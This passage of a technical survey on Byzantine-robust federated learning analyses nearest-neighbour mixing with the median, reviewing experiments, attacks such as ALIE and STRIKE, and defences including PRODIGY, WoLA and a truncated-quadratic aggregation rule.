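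The paper's first algorithm, Byz-DM21, smooths each client's gradients by taking a running average of their running average. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to reach an expected gradient length of ε, so halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds. The second, Byz-VR-DM21, also computes each new batch's gradient at the previous model, which lets the client correct its running average for the latest model update. This reduces the number of rounds to the order of 1/ε³, so halving ε takes eight times as many. But clients must compute two gradients per batch, and the loss on every individual example must be smooth.

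Both theorems leave a permanent term of 32κG² in the squared gradient, and their round counts apply only to targets with ε² of at least 64κG². The theorems cover any (f, κ)-robust rule, so the bound on κ′ can replace κ when mixing is used. For 1,001 clients and 10 attackers, the permanent term is 5.2G² with compression and 0.16G² with full gradients. Both figures are upper bounds, so the difference does not show that compression increases the actual error.

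### Noise with infinite variance

The momentum results assume that batch noise has a finite variance σ². With heavy-tailed noise, rare batches produce such extreme gradients that the variance may be infinite. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues) combines NNM with two safeguards. Clients shorten any gradient or momentum vector whose length exceeds a threshold, and the server normalises the aggregate as in Bolatov and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, an existing training method with NNM and Krum reached 56.5% accuracy under light-tailed noise but only 46.9% under heavy-tailed noise.

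Tao and colleagues assume a bound on the average of the gradient length raised to some power h, with 1 < h ≤ 2, instead of a bound on the variance. They prove that the average gradient length over a run approaches a level of order √(f/n)·G, which matches the lower bound. The removable part shrinks with the number of rounds T in proportion to T^(−(h − 1)/(3h − 2)), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds for h = 2 and about 32 times as many for h = 1.5.

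Their guarantee holds with high probability, so it limits the chance of a bad individual run much more directly than a bound on the expectation does. However, they apply the moment bound to the gradients as well as to the noise, and require it for every model. This bounds the length of each client's full gradient, which again rules out least-squares regression.

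## Tests in which the combination improves on the median alone

Allouah and colleagues tested the combination on handwritten digits, with four attackers among 17 clients. Mixing raised the median's accuracy by 12 to 60 percentage points under all five attacks they tried. With the same numbers of clients and attackers, mixing worsens the median's worst case, raising its coefficient κ from 1.60 to at least 1.8. The two results are compatible because the known worst cases need both an unlucky arrangement of honest updates and attackers who exploit it.

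### The five attacks

Let s be the honest mean and σ the vector of standard deviations of the honest values, one for each entry.

| Attack | What each Byzantine client sends |
|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | s + ησ |
| Fall of Empires | (1 − η)s, a negative multiple of the honest mean when η > 1 |
| Sign flipping | −s |
| Label flipping | An update computed on its own data, with each label l changed to 9 − l |
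| Mimic | A copy of one honest client's update |

The number η sets the strength of the first two attacks. In every round, Allouah and colleagues let the attackers try a range of values and use the one that moved the server's output farthest from the honest mean. This requires knowing the aggregation rule and every honest update, which the threat model allows. Label flipping doesn't require this knowledge, and a client with badly labelled data could do something similar by accident. For the mimic attack, the attackers used a heuristic from Karimireddy and colleagues to choose which client to copy.

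ALIE is hard to spot because, with η = 1, its vector is about as far from the honest mean as a typical honest client's. The squares of the entries of σ add up to the honest variance, so this distance is one honest standard deviation.

### Digits split unevenly among 17 clients

The main experiment used MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Allouah and colleagues divided it among the clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1, which left many clients with images of mostly one or two digits. Four of the 17 clients were Byzantine. The clients trained a convolutional network with about 176,000 parameters for 800 steps, using batches of 25 images and client momentum with β = 0.9. Each configuration ran with five random seeds.

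The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the variation across seeds after the ± sign. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.03 ± 0.70.

| Attack | Median alone | Bucketing, then median | NNM, then median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 68.74 ± 6.99 | 55.86 ± 10.00 | 80.52 ± 7.45 |
| Fall of Empires | 19.48 ± 10.97 | 42.80 ± 21.25 | 75.20 ± 8.80 |
| Label flipping | 33.34 ± 17.02 | 70.16 ± 11.65 | 93.42 ± 2.98 |
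| Sign flipping | 27.96 ± 9.97 | 50.96 ± 16.52 | 85.10 ± 6.05 |
| Mimic | 64.01 ± 12.77 | 94.43 ± 3.48 | 97.38 ± 0.70 |
| **Lowest of the five** | **19.48** | **42.80** | **75.20** |

For four of the attacks, the gain over the median alone is far larger than the variation between seeds. Under ALIE, the gain is about 12 points, but the ranges over the five seeds overlap, so the evidence is weaker.

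Bucketing, which averages random groups of updates, helped against every attack except ALIE, where it lowered the score by 13 points. With nine groups of two, the four attackers land in four different groups in about two rounds out of three.

Mixing does not fully restore normal accuracy. Under the Fall of Empires attack, the model still misclassified about one digit in four, compared with one in fifty without an attack. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether these errors were spread evenly across all digits or were mostly on digits that only one or two honest clients had in their data.

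### Reading the scores

Each of these figures is the highest accuracy a run reached at any point in its 800 steps, so a run that reached 80% and then collapsed is recorded as 80%. Final accuracies may be lower, and the server in the threat model could not pick out the best step because it has no clean data to test on. Taking the maximum favours erratic runs, so it may also overstate the accuracy of the median alone and of bucketing more than that of NNM.

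The lowest accuracy among the five attacks is also a much weaker test than a true worst case. Sign flipping is Fall of Empires with η fixed at 2, so the tuned attack should do at least as much damage. But against the trimmed mean without mixing, accuracy was 69.96% under Fall of Empires and 27.45% under sign flipping. Unless the search range left out 2, pushing the output as far as possible in each round did not do the most damage over the whole run. An attacker who planned several rounds ahead might also do more damage against NNM.

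The results are harder to interpret because two comparisons are missing, one of which is the median with no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues found, in the experiment described in the first section, that the median loses accuracy on unevenly divided digits even when every client is honest. Some of the improvement from mixing may therefore come from repairing this weakness rather than from resisting the attack. The mimic results support this explanation, since the median alone reached just 64% even though the attackers sent only copies of a genuine update.

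The other gap is plain averaging under attack, which arithmetic can partly fill. Under sign flipping, 13 honest clients contribute 13s and four attackers contribute −4s, so the average is 9s/17. This points in the right direction but is about half the correct length, so training would proceed as if at roughly half the learning rate. The median alone, though intended to be the safer rule, reached 28% under this attack.

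The same calculation for Fall of Empires gives an average of (1 − 4η/17)s, so the attackers reverse the direction of training only if η exceeds 4.25. Under ALIE, the average is off by 4η/17 honest standard deviations, or 0.24 when η = 1. Averaging remains unsafe against larger vectors, but several standard attacks are mild enough that a robust rule can lose more accuracy by discarding honest information than averaging would lose to the attack. A fair test of a defence should therefore include averaging.

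### The role of gradient clipping

The honest clients in these experiments also clipped their gradients, shortening any gradient longer than a fixed limit (2 on MNIST). The theory does not require clipping, but the main results depend on it.

In the published version of the paper, Allouah and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment without clipping. They saw the same pattern with α = 1 or 10, but with α = 0.1, the setting of the table above, no method, including NNM, withstood the attacks. They attribute this to exploding gradients, which they believe do more harm when some clients are Byzantine.

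A likely reason clipping helps is that it limits how far apart honest clients' updates can be. If no gradient is longer than 2, no honest momentum vector is longer than 2 either, and the variance of the honest updates cannot exceed 4. A robust rule guarantees an error of at most κ times that variance, so clipping also limits the server's error. Without clipping, one client with an unusual dataset can send a very long gradient, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. Clipping also distorts honest gradients, and the ones it shortens most may belong to clients with unusual data.

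The 75.20% result came from using clipping, client momentum, NNM and the median together. Adding only NNM and the median to an existing system is unlikely to give the same result on data this uneven.

### How much credit the median deserves

Allouah and colleagues also applied Krum, the geometric median and the trimmed mean after NNM. The next table summarises accuracy under the same five attacks, with and without mixing.

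| Rule | Lowest, rule alone | Lowest, with NNM | Average, rule alone | Average, with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 70.07 | 34.2 | 84.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48 | 75.20 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 79.04 | 60.1 | 86.9 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 75.27 | 81.3 | 86.9 |

The choice of rule matters much less with mixing, which reduces the gap between the best and worst averages from 47 points to less than 3. The trimmed mean has the highest minimum, but its lead over the median under Fall of Empires is smaller than the variation between seeds.

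Most of the remaining error probably comes from the shift that mixing causes in the honest clients' average, which none of these rules can undo. Choosing the median over the other three rules therefore adds little to the pair's accuracy, since the others limit the effect of the attackers' mixed updates about as well.

Allouah and colleagues found very similar results with three more rules after NNM, although they had no robustness guarantee for any of them:

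- Minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates with the smallest maximum distance between any two.
- Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest.
- MeaMed, which averages the values closest to the median in each entry.

The gain from mixing was large partly because the coordinate-wise median performed poorly on its own. Replacing it with the geometric median, without any mixing, would have raised average accuracy from 42.7% to 81.3%. Adding NNM to the geometric median raised the average by only another 5.6 points, though it raised the lowest score by 17 points.

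### Where mixing hurt

Under ALIE, the geometric median's accuracy fell from 92.01% to 81.26% when the server applied NNM first. This is the only one of the 20 combinations of rule and attack in which NNM lowered accuracy. The ranges across seeds overlap slightly, but there is a plausible mechanism for the drop.

If the attackers use strength η, the average squared distance from an honest update to their vector is (1 + η²) times the honest variance. With 13 honest clients, the average squared distance between two different honest updates is about 2.17 times that variance. For any η up to about 1.08, the attackers are therefore closer on average to an honest client than other honest clients are. A typical neighbour set contains all four attackers and leaves out four honest updates. Nearly every mixed update then contains the same malicious contribution, so no later rule can detect it as unusual.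 The geometric median used alone still receives 13 unmixed honest updates.

Mixing improved the coordinate-wise median under ALIE, but only because the median started low, at 68.74%. After mixing, all four rules were between 78% and 82%.

Bucketing hurt the geometric median far more under this attack, bringing it down to 39.83%. But with the geometric median, bucketing beat NNM under the other three milder attacks, scoring 91.30% against 86.33% under sign flipping. Allouah and colleagues argue that a defence should be chosen by its lowest score across attacks, since the server cannot know which attack to expect. By that standard, NNM is better for all four rules. An operator who expects mainly faulty labels or crashed devices might reasonably weigh the results differently.

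### More attackers and other data

The researchers also ran MNIST tests with six and eight Byzantine clients out of 17. Bucketing has no effect with that many attackers, so the curves compare NNM directly with the rules alone. The published curves cover only easier data splits, with α = 1 and α = 10 for six attackers and α = 10 for eight, so none combines the hardest split with these larger numbers of attackers.

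Allouah and colleagues also ran tests on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing instead of digits, and tests that trained with full gradients instead of random batches. With full gradients and four attackers, they reported the same pattern as in their main experiment. This suggests that the benefit of mixing does not depend on batch noise or momentum.

CIFAR-10, with its colour photographs, is a harder task. The clients trained a larger convolutional network for 2,000 steps with batches of 50, and clipped gradients at 5. With two attackers among 17 clients, the results depended heavily on the attack:

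- Under ALIE with α = 1, bucketing followed by the median ended close to 10%, which is no better than guessing. It was still at 10% with α = 10. NNM did much better at both levels of heterogeneity with every rule.
- Under label flipping, all methods reached good accuracy. With α = 10, NNM learned almost exactly as fast as plain averaging without attackers, while bucketing was slower.
- The other three attacks gave results similar to label flipping.

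These experiments compare NNM with bucketing rather than with the median alone, so they show little about how much mixing adds to the median on photographs. The setup was also unfavourable to bucketing. With two attackers, the researchers used groups of four, the largest size that is safe in theory. This splits the seventeen clients into only five groups, and the attackers contaminate two of them about 82% of the time. Groups of two would have left at most two contaminated groups out of nine, and Karimireddy and colleagues had found that size sufficient in their own tests.

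The CIFAR-10 runs with four attackers used only the mildest data split, and a higher momentum of 0.99.

### Measuring κ during training

The error ratio that Allouah and colleagues recorded in every round on CIFAR-10, described in the section on mixing, measures what an aggregation rule does more directly than accuracy. Its square is the smallest κ for which the robustness bound would have held for the actual honest clients in that round, so a height of 0.5 on the published curves corresponds to a κ of 0.25.

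The measure is useful because the convergence proof only needs to bound the error on the updates that clients actually send during training. The measured values could therefore replace the worst-case κ in the proof. A rule with a poor theoretical coefficient may still have a small error in every round of a real run.

The measured values depend on the attack, so each is only a lower bound on κ, and a low value may only mean that nobody tried the right attack. The test is fairly demanding within each family of attacks because the attackers tune the strength η to maximise the server's error. The curves compare NNM only with bucketing, so they cannot confirm that mixing reduced the median's error in each round.

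### Tests from 2026

The 2023 scores come from networks that were small even at the time, and are now mainly useful for comparing rules. Bolatov and colleagues ran a more recent test with 20 clients, three of them Byzantine. They applied NNM before Krum, the geometric median, and a rule they label "Coordinate-wise Median/Trimmed Mean".

Their MNIST split is severe because they sorted the images by digit and dealt them out in order, so each client held one or two digits. The clients trained a small fully connected network for 1,500 steps, and the researchers report final rather than maximum accuracy over three seeds. When the attackers sent the negative of their own gradients, the normalised method from the previous section reached 86.0 to 86.1% with all three rules. Ordinary momentum training reached 76.5 to 78.8% with a constant learning rate and 81.8% with a decaying one. The server's update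 method therefore changed accuracy by up to ten points, while the choice of rule after NNM changed it very little.

Under label flipping and an attack called mimic, accuracies were between 88 and 96%, and no training method was clearly better than the others. This mimic attack has little in common with the 2023 attack of the same name. The attackers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the average honest gradient, which makes it a delayed Fall of Empires attack with η = 3.

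Bolatov and colleagues tested seven values of the momentum coefficient β with six learning rates, using NNM and the geometric median against reversed gradients. Values of β from 0.9 to 0.99 consistently performed better than lower ones, which supports the choice of 0.9 in the 2023 experiments.

They also trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next character in about a million characters of Shakespeare. It had four layers and about 0.4 million parameters, and each client held a different stretch of the text. Perplexity measures how uncertain such a model is: a value of 10 is equivalent to choosing evenly among ten characters. An untrained model scored above 60. The normalised method with NNM gave the following results, where lower is better:

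| Attack | Geometric median | Krum | Coordinate-wise median/trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradients | 10.22 | 10.34 | 10.34 |
| Delayed "mimic" | 10.09 | 10.65 | 10.08 |
| ALIE, η = 1 | 10.59 | 10.73 | 10.66 |

Training still works under attack, and the three rules again have similar scores. But all of these runs use nearest-neighbour mixing, so there is no way to tell from them what mixing adds. It is also unclear how much the attacks lower the scores, because there is no score for training without attacks.

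Most of the evidence that mixing improves the median still comes from small image classifiers, especially the 2023 MNIST experiments. The language-model experiment usefully extends it, but the model is tiny by current standards and was trained from scratch. Honest updates may be spread quite differently when clients fine-tune a large pretrained model. The ByzFL library should make the missing comparisons easier to run.

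## Attacks that defeat the combination

Nearest-neighbour mixing keeps an attacker's vector out of an average only if enough honest updates are closer. To get in, attackers can all send the same vector, chosen from inside the spread of the honest updates. The copies enter most neighbour sets and displace the most distant honest updates, so most mixed updates shift in the same direction. The median does not correct this shift, because it limits only the influence of a minority of its inputs and most of them have shifted.

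Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, and three of them are Byzantine. The honest clients send 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 12 and 14, whose mean is 6. All three attackers send 0.

| Update | Its seven nearest values | Mixed update |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and the three attackers' zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.86 |
| 10, 12 and 14 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 12, 14 | 6 |

Mixing gives the three honest clients with unusual data the correct average of 6, but the other seven mixed updates outnumber theirs, so the output is 0.86. In this example, each step of the defence moves the result further from 6, since the plain average of all ten updates would be 4.2 and the median without mixing would be 1.5.

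Because neighbours must be close, one attacker can pull an average only so far, but several attackers can still pull it the same way.

### A shift in every mixed update

When a model has many parameters, attackers can move all the mixed updates at once, as ALIE probably did in Allouah and colleagues' digit experiment. Suppose the same ten clients train a large model, and honest values vary independently around their mean in each entry. The distance calculation from that experiment then puts ALIE's vector closer to each honest update than the other honest updates are, for any attack strength η below about 1.15.

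Each honest client's neighbour set then contains its own update, the three malicious copies and only three of the other six honest updates. Each attacker's set contains the three copies and four honest updates. The malicious vector therefore has weight 3/7 in every mixed update, which shifts all ten by about 3η/7 honest standard deviations in every entry.

For other numbers of clients, the shift is about ηf/(n − f) standard deviations. Plain averaging would shift by only ηf/n, because it doesn't drop any honest updates to make room for the attackers' updates, but it puts no limit on η.

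In the composition proof, this shift is B, the distance between the original honest mean and the mean of the honest clients' mixed updates. With η = 1, mixing reduces the variance of those updates to about 4% of V, but B² is about 18% of V, so the mixed updates cluster tightly around a point away from the original honest mean.

ALIE also pushes every parameter in the same direction in every round, because it adds a multiple of the vector of standard deviations, whose entries are never negative. The model drifts until the honest gradients are large enough to cancel the push.

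The attack does not require clients to have different data, because noise from random batches also contributes to V. If the honest standard deviation is five times the length of the honest mean, an attack with η = 1 adds a vector about twice as long as the honest mean. Client momentum with β = 0.9 divides the noise's standard deviation by about 4.4, which would reduce the added vector to about half the length of the honest mean. Momentum does not reduce the part of V that comes from differences in data.

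### ALIE with a tuned strength

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them Byzantine, training a network with 1.3 million parameters. In every round, the attackers tried several ALIE strengths, up to two standard deviations, and used the one that moved the server's output farthest from the honest mean. The table gives final accuracy in percent for NNM followed by the median. Random guessing would score 10%.

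| What honest clients send | Identically distributed data, no attack | Identically distributed data, ALIE | α = 0.1, no attack | α = 0.1, ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 78.54 | 10.00 | 60.02 | 10.00 |
| One gradient, with momentum | 78.11 | 51.91 | 57.89 | 10.26 |
| Result of ten local steps | 85.44 | 57.80 | 77.07 | 11.69 |
| Ten local steps, with momentum | 85.24 | 80.57 | 76.92 | 15.89 |

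Without noise reduction, training fails completely even when all clients draw from the same distribution. Momentum and local steps average over several batches, and together they recover nearly all of the lost accuracy on identically distributed data. They hardly help when clients' data differ (α = 0.1). These results are consistent with attackers hiding first in batch noise and then, once that is gone, in the differences between clients' data.

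Plain averaging did slightly worse than the combination on identically distributed data, reaching 78.61% with momentum and ten local steps. The calculation above suggests that this is because attackers can use η = 2 against averaging, for a shift of 0.6 standard deviations. Against mixing, most neighbour sets exclude their updates above η = 1.15, where the shift is about 0.49. With α = 0.1, averaging scored 23.59% and the combination 15.89%. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may mean little.

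A weak version of Fall of Empires shows the effect of displacement more clearly. The attackers send the honest mean reversed and shrunk to at most a tenth of its length. The plain average still points in the right direction and keeps about two-thirds of the honest mean's length. With single gradients, no momentum and α = 0.1, averaging reached 54.07% accuracy, while the combination reached only 23.40%. When honest updates differ greatly, a vector near zero is closer to each of them than they are to one another. Mixing then includes the near-zero vectors and leaves out useful honest updates.

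The combination reached 57.05% against a strong version of the same attack, whose vectors were at least ten times as long as the honest mean. Averaging fell to 10.00% against this version.

### More clients, fewer attackers and different handwriting

A smaller share of attackers does less damage but still causes a large loss. With 20 clients, α = 0.1, ten local steps and no momentum, Ergisi and colleagues measured these accuracies for the combination under ALIE:

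| Byzantine clients out of 20 | Approximate shift, in standard deviations | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11η | 51.31 ± 2.86 |
| 4 | 0.25η | 32.00 ± 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.43η | 17.45 ± 3.95 |

The number of clients matters less than the attackers' share. Ergisi and colleagues tested NNM followed by the trimmed mean, increasing the total from 10 to 50 clients while keeping the attackers' share at 20%. With momentum, accuracy under ALIE stayed between 35% and 46%, with no steady trend.

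ALIE also works when clients differ in something other than their mix of classes. In FEMNIST, which contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, clients differ in handwriting. With 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, the combination reached about 88% accuracy without an attack. Under ALIE, accuracy fell to 5.38% without momentum and 6.18% with it. All three seeds with momentum gave the same score, which suggests the models were predicting the same character for every image. With 100 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, accuracy under ALIE was 4.03%.

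Replacing the median with another rule after NNM rarely helps. In the 20-client CIFAR-10 test with six attackers, all five rules that Ergisi and colleagues placed after NNM had between 14% and 21% accuracy under ALIE. The main exception was centred clipping on FEMNIST, which starts from the previous round's aggregate and limits how far each update can move it. With 20 clients and no momentum, centred clipping after NNM kept 79.82% accuracy under ALIE but fell to 5.63% under the strong version of Fall of Empires. With 100 clients, it also failed under ALIE.

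The theory allows for these failures. For ten clients and three attackers, Allouah and colleagues' formulas give an upper bound of about 45 on κ′, so the squared error could be up to about 45 times the honest variance. The counterexample with attackers near −1 shows that κ′ is at least 3 for these numbers, whichever robust rule follows NNM. ALIE can ruin training with a much smaller error. In the independent-noise example, its squared error is only about a fifth of V, but V may be so large compared with the honest mean that this is enough.

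Allouah and colleagues got a very different result on MNIST, where the combination reached 80.52% accuracy under ALIE. Attackers made up a smaller share of their clients, the images were easier to classify, and the reported figure was each run's highest accuracy instead of its final one. Their honest clients also clipped their gradients, which Ergisi and colleagues do not list among their training steps. No experiment has changed these settings one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the difference.

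### Hiding in the densest group

ALIE places its vectors relative to the honest mean. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that malicious vectors can often hide better in a dense group of honest gradients to one side of the mean. When clients' data differ, many honest gradients form such a group, while a few distant ones balance them on the other side. They call this pattern gradient skew and their attack that exploits it STRIKE.

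The attack has three steps:

1. The attackers compute the mean and the coordinate-wise median of the honest gradients. In a lopsided distribution, the densest region usually lies on the same side of the mean as the median.
2. They select the n − 2f honest gradients that lie farthest in the direction from the mean to the median.
3. They all send the average of this group, pushed further away from the honest mean. The push is as large as possible without making any attacker farther from a group member than the group's two most distant members are from each other.

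The f attackers and a group of n − 2f honest clients send n − f similar vectors, which is the number of honest clients the server expects. The other f honest clients therefore look like the attackers.

The opening example follows this method. The honest median is 3 and the mean is 6, so the attackers select 0, 1, 2 and 3. The lowest value within 3 of all four is 0. This is a practical version of the ambiguity behind the lower bound on κ.

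Liu and colleagues tested mixing on ImageNet-12, a set of photographs in 12 classes. NNM followed by the median had 39.61% accuracy under STRIKE, compared with between 57% and 66% under three other attacks. The next table compares accuracies under STRIKE with and without mixing. The table includes RFA, which approximates the geometric median, and DnC, which looks for outliers with a spectral method.

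| Rule | Without NNM | With NNM |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 42.98 | 39.61 |
| RFA | 43.30 | 40.38 |
| DnC | 53.40 | 38.91 |

Mixing made all three rules less accurate under the STRIKE attack. The median lost little accuracy, and the scores with mixing have no error ranges, but nothing suggests that mixing protects against this attack. The evidence covers only one dataset. In tests without mixing, Liu and colleagues also found that STRIKE's advantage over other attacks shrinks as clients' data become more alike.

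STRIKE needs less information than the tuned ALIE attack. The attackers must see the honest gradients, but they do not need to know the server's aggregation rule or simulate its output.

Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues made the mimic attack harder to filter in a similar way in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025). Their attackers copy an honest update that is far from the mean but has other honest updates around it. The attackers score each candidate by its distance from the mean, then reduce the score for every honest client that would rank it among its most distant updates. Since NNM drops the f most distant updates, the score favours updates that will stay in many neighbour sets. On CIFAR-10, this was often the most damaging of their five attacks against mixing.

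### Penalising suspicious similarity

Honest clients with different data rarely send nearly identical vectors, while colluding attackers often do. Ergisi and colleagues built their aggregation rule, PRODIGY, on this difference. It gives each client two scores:

- The proximity score is the inverse of the sum of squared distances to other clients, leaving out the f − 1 nearest and the f farthest.
- The dissimilarity score is the standard deviation of the client's update and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, divided by the length of their mean.

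The server multiplies the two scores, discards the f clients with the lowest products and takes a weighted average of the rest. If all f attackers send the same vector, each attacker's nearest neighbours are the other attackers. Their standard deviation is zero, so their scores are also zero and the server discards them.

The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them Byzantine, α = 0.1, momentum and ten local steps.

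| Attack | Plain averaging | NNM, then median | PRODIGY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.88 | 76.92 | 66.15 |
| ALIE | 23.59 | 15.89 | 57.16 |
| Fall of Empires, weak | 68.54 | 59.18 | 64.88 |
| Fall of Empires, strong | 10.00 | 67.22 | 66.08 |
| Label flipping | 55.24 | 61.44 | 57.86 |
| Sign flipping | 63.96 | 58.70 | 46.65 |
| **Lowest under attack** | **10.00** | **15.89** | **46.65** |

PRODIGY's lowest score is almost three times that of the combination, though it loses about 11 points when there is no attack. It does even better on FEMNIST under ALIE, scoring about 83% with 20 clients and 88% with 100.

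PRODIGY's weakness is sign flipping, where each attacker reverses the gradient from its own data. The reversed gradients differ from one another, so the dissimilarity score does not detect them. In the 20-client test on CIFAR-10, PRODIGY was 8 to 12 points behind the combination under this attack. Ergisi and colleagues measured distances between updates during a run and found a malicious update that was closer to an honest update than another honest update was. Plain averaging often performed best against sign flipping when clients used momentum.

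PRODIGY has no robustness proof, and attackers can exploit its published formula. The dissimilarity score divides by the length of a mean, so attackers can inflate it by sending different vectors that nearly cancel. Suppose seven honest clients send 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, and three attackers send −1, 0 and 1.001. The attackers' mean is almost zero, which raises their scores to between 5 and 8, while no honest client scores above 0.04. The server discards three honest clients, keeps all the attackers and returns about 0.18 instead of roughly 10.

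Attackers can make their scores arbitrarily large by moving their mean closer to zero. The honest variance can also be arbitrarily small, so no finite κ covers the rule in this form. A lower limit on the denominator might close this gap. None of the tested attacks was designed against PRODIGY's scores, and Ergisi and colleagues left the search for the best colluding attack to future work.

### Giving every client the same label mix

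Another approach is to remove the disagreement among honest clients before the server aggregates their updates. When clients differ only in how common each class is in their data, a client's gradient is approximately a weighted average of one gradient per class, and only the weights differ between clients. Erbani and colleagues proposed a loss function, WoLA (Worker Label Alignment), that gives every client the same weights.

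The server announces a target share qᶜ for each class c. Each client then multiplies its loss on every example of class c by qᶜ/pᶜ, where pᶜ is that class's share of the client's own data. For example, if the target is half cats and half dogs, a client with 90% cats and 10% dogs gives each cat picture a weight of 0.56 and each dog picture a weight of 5, so both classes contribute equally to its gradient.

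Erbani and colleagues tested WoLA with 17 clients, using momentum, gradient clipping and batches of 128 examples. The table gives accuracy on MNIST under the most damaging of five attacks. Each accuracy is averaged over all of training, including the early rounds.

| Byzantine clients | α = 3: NNM, then median | α = 3: with WoLA added | α = 1: NNM, then median | α = 1: with WoLA added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
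| 2 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| 4 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| 6 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 87.0 | 92.4 |
| 8 | 61.0 | 90.9 | 32.1 | 84.7 |

The combination did much better in these results than in those on CIFAR-10. Even six attackers did little damage when the data were distributed fairly uniformly, and ALIE had almost no effect with α = 3. The combination failed with eight attackers, close to half of the clients, and sign flipping did the most harm in that case. With α = 3, accuracy under that attack varied by 35 points between seeds, so some runs may have trained normally while others collapsed.

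The combination fails sooner when the images are harder and the data more uneven. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.3 and four attackers, the worst-case accuracy of NNM, averaged over four aggregation rules including the median, was 17.9%. Adding WoLA, which changes the loss, raised it to 49.7%. WoLA without NNM reached 46.9%, so most of the improvement came from the change in loss.

Adding WoLA also reduced the disagreement between honest gradients. On MNIST with α = 0.3 and six attackers, their mean squared distance from the average fell from 4.88 with NNM alone to 0.46. A robust rule can then have a much smaller error even if κ does not improve.

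A drawback of WoLA is that it changes training on the clients, while NNM only changes the server. The server must also choose the target shares. It could take them from national statistics or agree on them with the clients, but otherwise the clients have to reveal how common each class is in their data. For hospitals, that could disclose which diseases they treat.

Byzantine clients can lie about these shares. Erbani and colleagues had all the attackers claim to hold only the rarest class, while the server combined the claims with the geometric median. With NNM and the coordinate-wise median, worst-case accuracy on MNIST with α = 1 and eight attackers fell from 84.7% to 65.1%, again with large differences between seeds. With six attackers, it fell only from 92.4% to 91.8%.

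WoLA can also lower accuracy when there are few attackers. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, with α = 0.3 and two attackers, adding WoLA reduced NNM's average accuracy from 69.6% to 64.0%. A likely reason is that a client with only a few examples of a class has to give them very large weights, which makes its gradient noisy. If a client has no examples of a class, no weighting can supply the missing gradient. WoLA also assumes that examples of the same class look alike across clients, so it would not remove the handwriting differences that ALIE exploited on FEMNIST.

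### Replacing mixing and the median

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, replaced both steps with a single rule. They point out that the proved bound for mixing is lower than a rule's own κ only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ). This limit is less than one ninth for every rule, so the bound does not justify mixing when one ninth or more of the clients are attackers.

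Their truncated-quadratic rule starts from an estimate of the honest mean and repeats two steps:

1. The server finds all updates within a distance τ of the estimate.
2. It adds up their differences from the estimate, divides the sum by n and moves the estimate by the result.

Updates beyond τ have no effect, whereas clipping would only limit their influence. However, a distant honest client also loses all its influence, as it can with nearest-neighbour mixing.

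The choice of τ is the difficult part. If δ is the attackers' share of the clients, the theory uses

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (squared distance from the estimate to the honest mean + honest variance)

The server can't compute the mean or variance of the honest updates directly, so it uses the coordinate-wise median in place of the mean and estimates the variance from the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, taken separately for each entry. In tests on MNIST, Wang and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the true threshold.

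The estimate can be badly wrong when honest updates are skewed. In the opening example, the true mean and variance give a threshold of about 9.3. The rule excludes only the honest value 14 and settles at 3.11, much closer to 6 than the combination's 0.86. But the median and median absolute deviation of the ten updates are both 1.5, because neither measure reflects how far away the three distant honest clients are. The estimated threshold is only about 2.5, so the rule excludes 10, 12 and 14 and also settles at 0.86.

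Wang and colleagues state that with the true threshold, the rule is robust for every δ below 1/2, with

κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

This coefficient is proportional to δ when attackers are rare, as an order-optimal coefficient should be, but it is too small in at least one case. Suppose that of 20 clients, eight are attackers who send 25, ten are honest and send −20, and two are honest and send −26. The honest mean is −21 and the variance is 5. If the rule starts at 0, which the theorem allows, the true threshold is about 25.9. The two honest values at −26 are just outside it. The attackers' total pull of 200 exactly cancels the pull of the other ten honest clients, so the estimate never moves. The squared error is 441, or 88 times the variance, while the formula gives a κ of about 79.

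On MNIST, with seven of the 20 clients Byzantine and half of the data sorted by digit, the lowest accuracy of nearest-neighbour mixing with the median under six attacks was 91.54%, compared with 57.84% for the median alone. On CIFAR-10, with four of the 25 clients Byzantine and 40% of the data sorted by class, the corresponding figures were 68.24% and 51.23%.

The direct comparison with NNM followed by the median is much narrower, using only MNIST and a strong version of the Fall of Empires attack. With six attackers among 20 clients, the malicious vectors were seven times as long as the honest mean. The combination stayed accurate with up to nine attackers when half the data were sorted, although the truncated-quadratic rule was better throughout. With six attackers and more than 80% of the data sorted, the combination failed.

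This failure can occur even though mixing should be good at removing exaggerated vectors, because a vector seven times as long as the honest mean may be no farther from an honest update than other honest updates are. If the honest updates point in very different directions, they largely cancel in the average, so even several times that average can lie within their spread. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to malicious updates entering the neighbour sets as heterogeneity grows.

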